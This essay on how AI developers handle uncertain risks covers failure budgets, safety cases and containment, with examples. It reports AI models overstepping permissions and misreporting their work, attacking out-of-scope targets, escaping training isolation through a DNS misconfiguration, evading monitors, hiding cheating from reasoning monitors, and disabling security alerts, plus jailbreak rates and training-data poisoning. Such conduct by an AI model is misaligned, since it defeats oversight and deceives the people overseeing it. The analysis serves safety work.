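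Checking the training data has a similar weakness. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans described how his team added 90 biographical facts to a model's training data, such as a person's favourite soup or composer. None of these facts would have worried an auditor on its own, but the model inferred from them that the person was Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him.

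Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that a system might behave well only until it has enough power to stop. They call this an engineering problem and point out that defenders can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add several layers of protection outside it. These are real advantages, but GPT-6 Astra could evade OpenAI's monitors when told to, which suggests that some of them may shrink as models improve.

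The Hugging Face attack shows another gap in the argument from staged adoption. Those agents were still being tested, so nobody had given them important work because of a good record.

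## Which precautions suit which kind of unpredictability?

A company can plan for mistakes that happen at a known rate. Such planning is little help if the company doesn't know whether its AI agent could break out of a test environment, or what the agent would do afterwards. The best precaution depends on what the company doesn't know, whether it could undo the harm, and whether it would learn anything by waiting.

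### Four decision rules

If errors are random and independent, and people can correct them afterwards, a company can set a failure budget, which is the number of errors it will accept in a given period. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each month the bookkeeper's firm pays 2,000 invoices and can correct up to 10 wrong payments. An error rate of 0.5% gives an average of 10 errors a month, but the firm would still exceed its budget in about 42% of months. To stay within budget in 96% of months, it needs an error rate of about 0.3%.

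Redundancy can achieve the same thing with a worse assistant. If the assistant makes 20 errors a month and a separate check catches 80% of them, an average of four get through, and the firm will exceed its budget about once in 30 years. This works only if the check doesn't share the assistant's blind spots.

A failure budget doesn't suit a capability that could cause a disaster the first time someone uses it. The developer should instead assume that the model has any dangerous capability testers can't rule out. If £1 million of precautions would prevent a loss of £50 million, the developer should take them whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above 2%. The developer will therefore often guard against capabilities the model turns out not to have.

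A safety margin applies the same idea to test scores. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous when it can score 60% on a certain test. Two settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. If better elicitation might triple the score on this test too, precautions should start when the model scores 20%.

When a system's goal is in doubt, its developer can't calculate how often the system will do harm, but can limit how much harm it can do. If a purchasing agent can spend only £500 a day before somebody reviews its orders, it can't waste more than that each day, whatever its goal, as long as it can't get around the limit.

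Delay is another option, but it only helps if it produces evidence. In an invented case, a company would earn £10 million by deploying an agent if its goal is harmless and lose £100 million if its goal is harmful. There is an 8% chance that the goal is harmful, so deploying now is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = £1.2 million on average. Waiting a month costs £1 million. If tests during that month would expose three quarters of harmful goals and raise no false alarms, waiting is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 − 1 = £6.2 million. If an agent with a harmful goal would pass every test, the company learns nothing and waiting is worth only £0.2 million.

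Strategic behaviour calls for changing the agent's incentives. Suppose a coding agent scores 1 point for passing a test, 0 for admitting that it couldn't fix the bug, and −1 if a reviewer catches it cheating. If the chance of being caught is c, cheating scores 1 − 2c on average, which beats admitting failure when c is below 50%. Raising the score for an honest admission to 0.7 lowers that threshold to 15%. But the agent then also does better to admit failure than to submit a fix with less than a 70% chance of passing.

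### Presuming that Astra was dangerous

OpenAI applied the presumption rule to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches a High threshold. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the policy also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad aim.

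On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It took these precautions because of capability uncertainty. To reverse them, OpenAI would have needed evidence that skilled testers with good tools and plenty of computing time had failed to get such attacks out of Astra, and that they had failed because Astra lacked the skills.

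According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did much better on it than Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

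From then on, a failed attack on another system would not have been enough to reverse the decision. OpenAI would have had to find that the successes weren't genuine or didn't extend beyond a few targets. The published evidence is weakest on the second point, because it describes only a few targets in detail and the first definition of Critical requires many systems. But if OpenAI was wrong, the mistake only led to precautions that Astra didn't need.

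OpenAI still released Astra two days later because it judged the safeguards sufficient, which was a separate judgement from the one about capability. In tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. An 8.5% failure rate might be acceptable for honest mistakes, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 30 would have a 93% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI therefore added separate classifiers, monitored risky accounts more closely, and limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities.

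OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack systems on its own initiative by recreating the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and tempting targets nearby. Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is good evidence that Astra no longer does what the earlier agents did in that situation. It is much weaker evidence about other situations, and in AISI's security test Astra did attack targets outside its scope.

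### Two thresholds for one model

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 5.5 was also about capability. Anthropic judged that the model had reached one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next. To reverse the first judgment, it would have needed evidence that the model's apparent help was useless in practice, such as a trial in which people with the model did no better than people without it. A single convincing demonstration could have been enough to reverse the second. A verdict of "not reached" is therefore easier to overturn, and should leave a margin in case better elicitation reveals more capability.

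Developers often support such verdicts by comparing a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 5 notes that this model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it showed no new concerning alignment properties. The comparison is reasonable because a weaker model is usually less dangerous than a stronger one of the same family, but it may still be better at one dangerous task. If the assessment of the older model was wrong, the new verdict is also based on that mistake.

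### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

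OpenAI knew that the model sometimes overstepped its authority, so the remaining doubt was about why, and what else it might do with wider access, which is at least partly goal uncertainty. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal one about a model that would not have been good for users. A company can reach that conclusion from the failure rate alone, without any view about the model's goal.

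New tests could have reversed the decision if they had shown that GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within its scope at least as reliably as its predecessor, including in situations that OpenAI had not used to correct it. Evidence that unclear instructions caused the overstepping would also have helped, because OpenAI could have rewritten the instructions. The model's dishonesty raises the standard of proof, because its own reports might be false and testers would have to check its actions in logs. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model again with more reinforcement learning, which suggests that it blames the training that came after the base model for the problem.

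An earlier pause shows how a delay can produce evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model in limited internal use for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access.

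In August, OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's new caution to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber skills. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Better security restricts what a model with a bad goal can do during training, but it doesn't reveal whether a model has such a goal.

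### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for use in a particular context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee that an AI system is safe in the real world is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

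In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers complete structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run with their most advanced models. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The documents would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another staff member would write a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. Any senior reviewer could veto the run alone, and training would stop automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time.

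Such a case can deal with random failures fairly well, because a team can measure how often its monitor misses a known kind of misbehaviour and estimate how many incidents to expect during the run.

Capability uncertainty is harder to guard against because training changes what the model can do. An argument that the sandbox will hold has to apply to the model at the end of the run, which doesn't exist yet. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a partial solution, in which partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox so that the team can find and close gaps. The team would then have to update the argument as the model improves.

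The documents can't establish the model's goal, but they can argue that containment will limit the harm whatever the goal is. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) takes this approach. Because OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, it relies heavily on isolation during training and considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

With isolation, the question is whether the model can get out, which depends on its capability rather than its goal. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September, a model in training used a faulty setting in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to gain some access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It now has a control system that can cut off a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a command to stop.

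Several layers of protection can make a safety case look stronger than it is. The probability of harm by this route is

P(tries to escape) × P(escapes | tries) × P(monitor misses it | escapes).

Multiplying invented values of 10%, 5% and 10% gives 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. But a model skilled enough to escape is probably also better at evading the monitor. If the monitor would miss 80% of such escapes instead of 10%, the probability is 0.4%, or 1 in 250. A team that measured its monitor only on ordinary misbehaviour would not notice the difference.

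The argument may also contain a mistake. Suppose a safety case puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that it has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 2%. The overall risk is then about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. This makes the dissent report one of the most useful parts of OpenAI's proposal, if its author has enough time and independence to find flaws.

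A model that adjusts its behaviour when it recognises a test is the hardest case. The guidelines would include tracking how often models recognise tests and setting limits that block a run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports that, surprisingly, models that often adjusted to tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so their test results made them look worse than they were. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. OpenAI also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to keep changing tasks and environments until a model misbehaves, and plans to make this a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

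The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a case written for a training run doesn't justify releasing the model or letting staff use it for practical work. By November, OpenAI required a separate safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

### Remedies that hide the evidence

Training against a visible behaviour can remove the evidence of a problem without fixing it. In an invented example, a monitor reads a coding agent's reasoning and flags every run in which the agent mentions that it is cheating. The developer then trains the agent to avoid being flagged.

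| | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs that mention it | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| After training, if the agent cheats less | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| After training, if the agent mentions it less | 10% | 16% | 1.6% |

The flags fall by the same amount in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs a check that was not used in training, such as comparing the test files before and after each run.

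OpenAI came close to this situation by accident when, during some of its reinforcement learning, the models that graded runs could see the chain of thought. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* warns that rewarding the reasoning itself may teach a model to write misleading reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence that the mistake did not damage monitorability, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI's training guidelines now advise against showing automated graders the chain of thought.

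GPT-6 Astra's alignment scores improved while its monitorability fell, which makes the improvement harder to confirm. OpenAI does not claim that one change caused the other.

Containment can also hide evidence about a model's goals. OpenAI acknowledges that when safeguards block a model's actions, the company learns less about how the model would act without them. A model trained without internet access also has no record of using it well. A developer should therefore widen the model's access in small steps and not treat good behaviour in a sandbox as proof that the model is ready for open access.

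A wrong diagnosis can also lead to the wrong remedy. OpenAI describes an agent that a user had told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent misread the instruction as covering monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A vote among copies of the agent given the same instruction might not have helped. A clearer instruction would address the misunderstanding. Removing the agent's permission to change the alerts would prevent the harm even if the diagnosis was wrong.

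### Would one cautious policy be better?

One could argue for treating every kind of unpredictability alike, because diagnosing which kind is present takes time and can fail. A developer would assume that the system is capable and has a bad goal, restrict its access and wait. A single rule like this is easier to check. A company under commercial pressure to release a model also has a motive to dismiss a worrying result as random error, but under this rule doing so wouldn't lift the restrictions. OpenAI's use of several layers of protection partly reflects this reasoning, because some of the layers limit harm whatever its cause.

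The cautious policy takes considerable computing and time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The stricter security also delayed research, and OpenAI had to move its safety and alignment work to secured environments along with everything else. The policy can therefore slow the safety research that would make it less necessary.

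False alarms also affect users. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 tasks a day, of which 10 are harmful. If it catches nine of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff will receive about 1,009 alerts a day, and fewer than 1% of them will involve harmful tasks. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may start approving everything.

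A company that restrains itself alone may also lose ground to its rivals. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each agreed capability threshold, and that the first threshold focus on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any safety incidents.

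OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which is exp(loss) and so measures how well a model predicts text. A common number would make the policy simple, but perplexity is a poor guide to particular skills for the same reason that training loss is. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they can attack a network. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures.

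The single policy works better as a starting point. A developer can restrict a new system broadly at first, then relax each restriction only when there is evidence about the danger it guards against. If an assistant has paid thousands of invoices correctly, the developer could justify fewer duplicate checks on payments, but not giving the assistant access to the company's servers.
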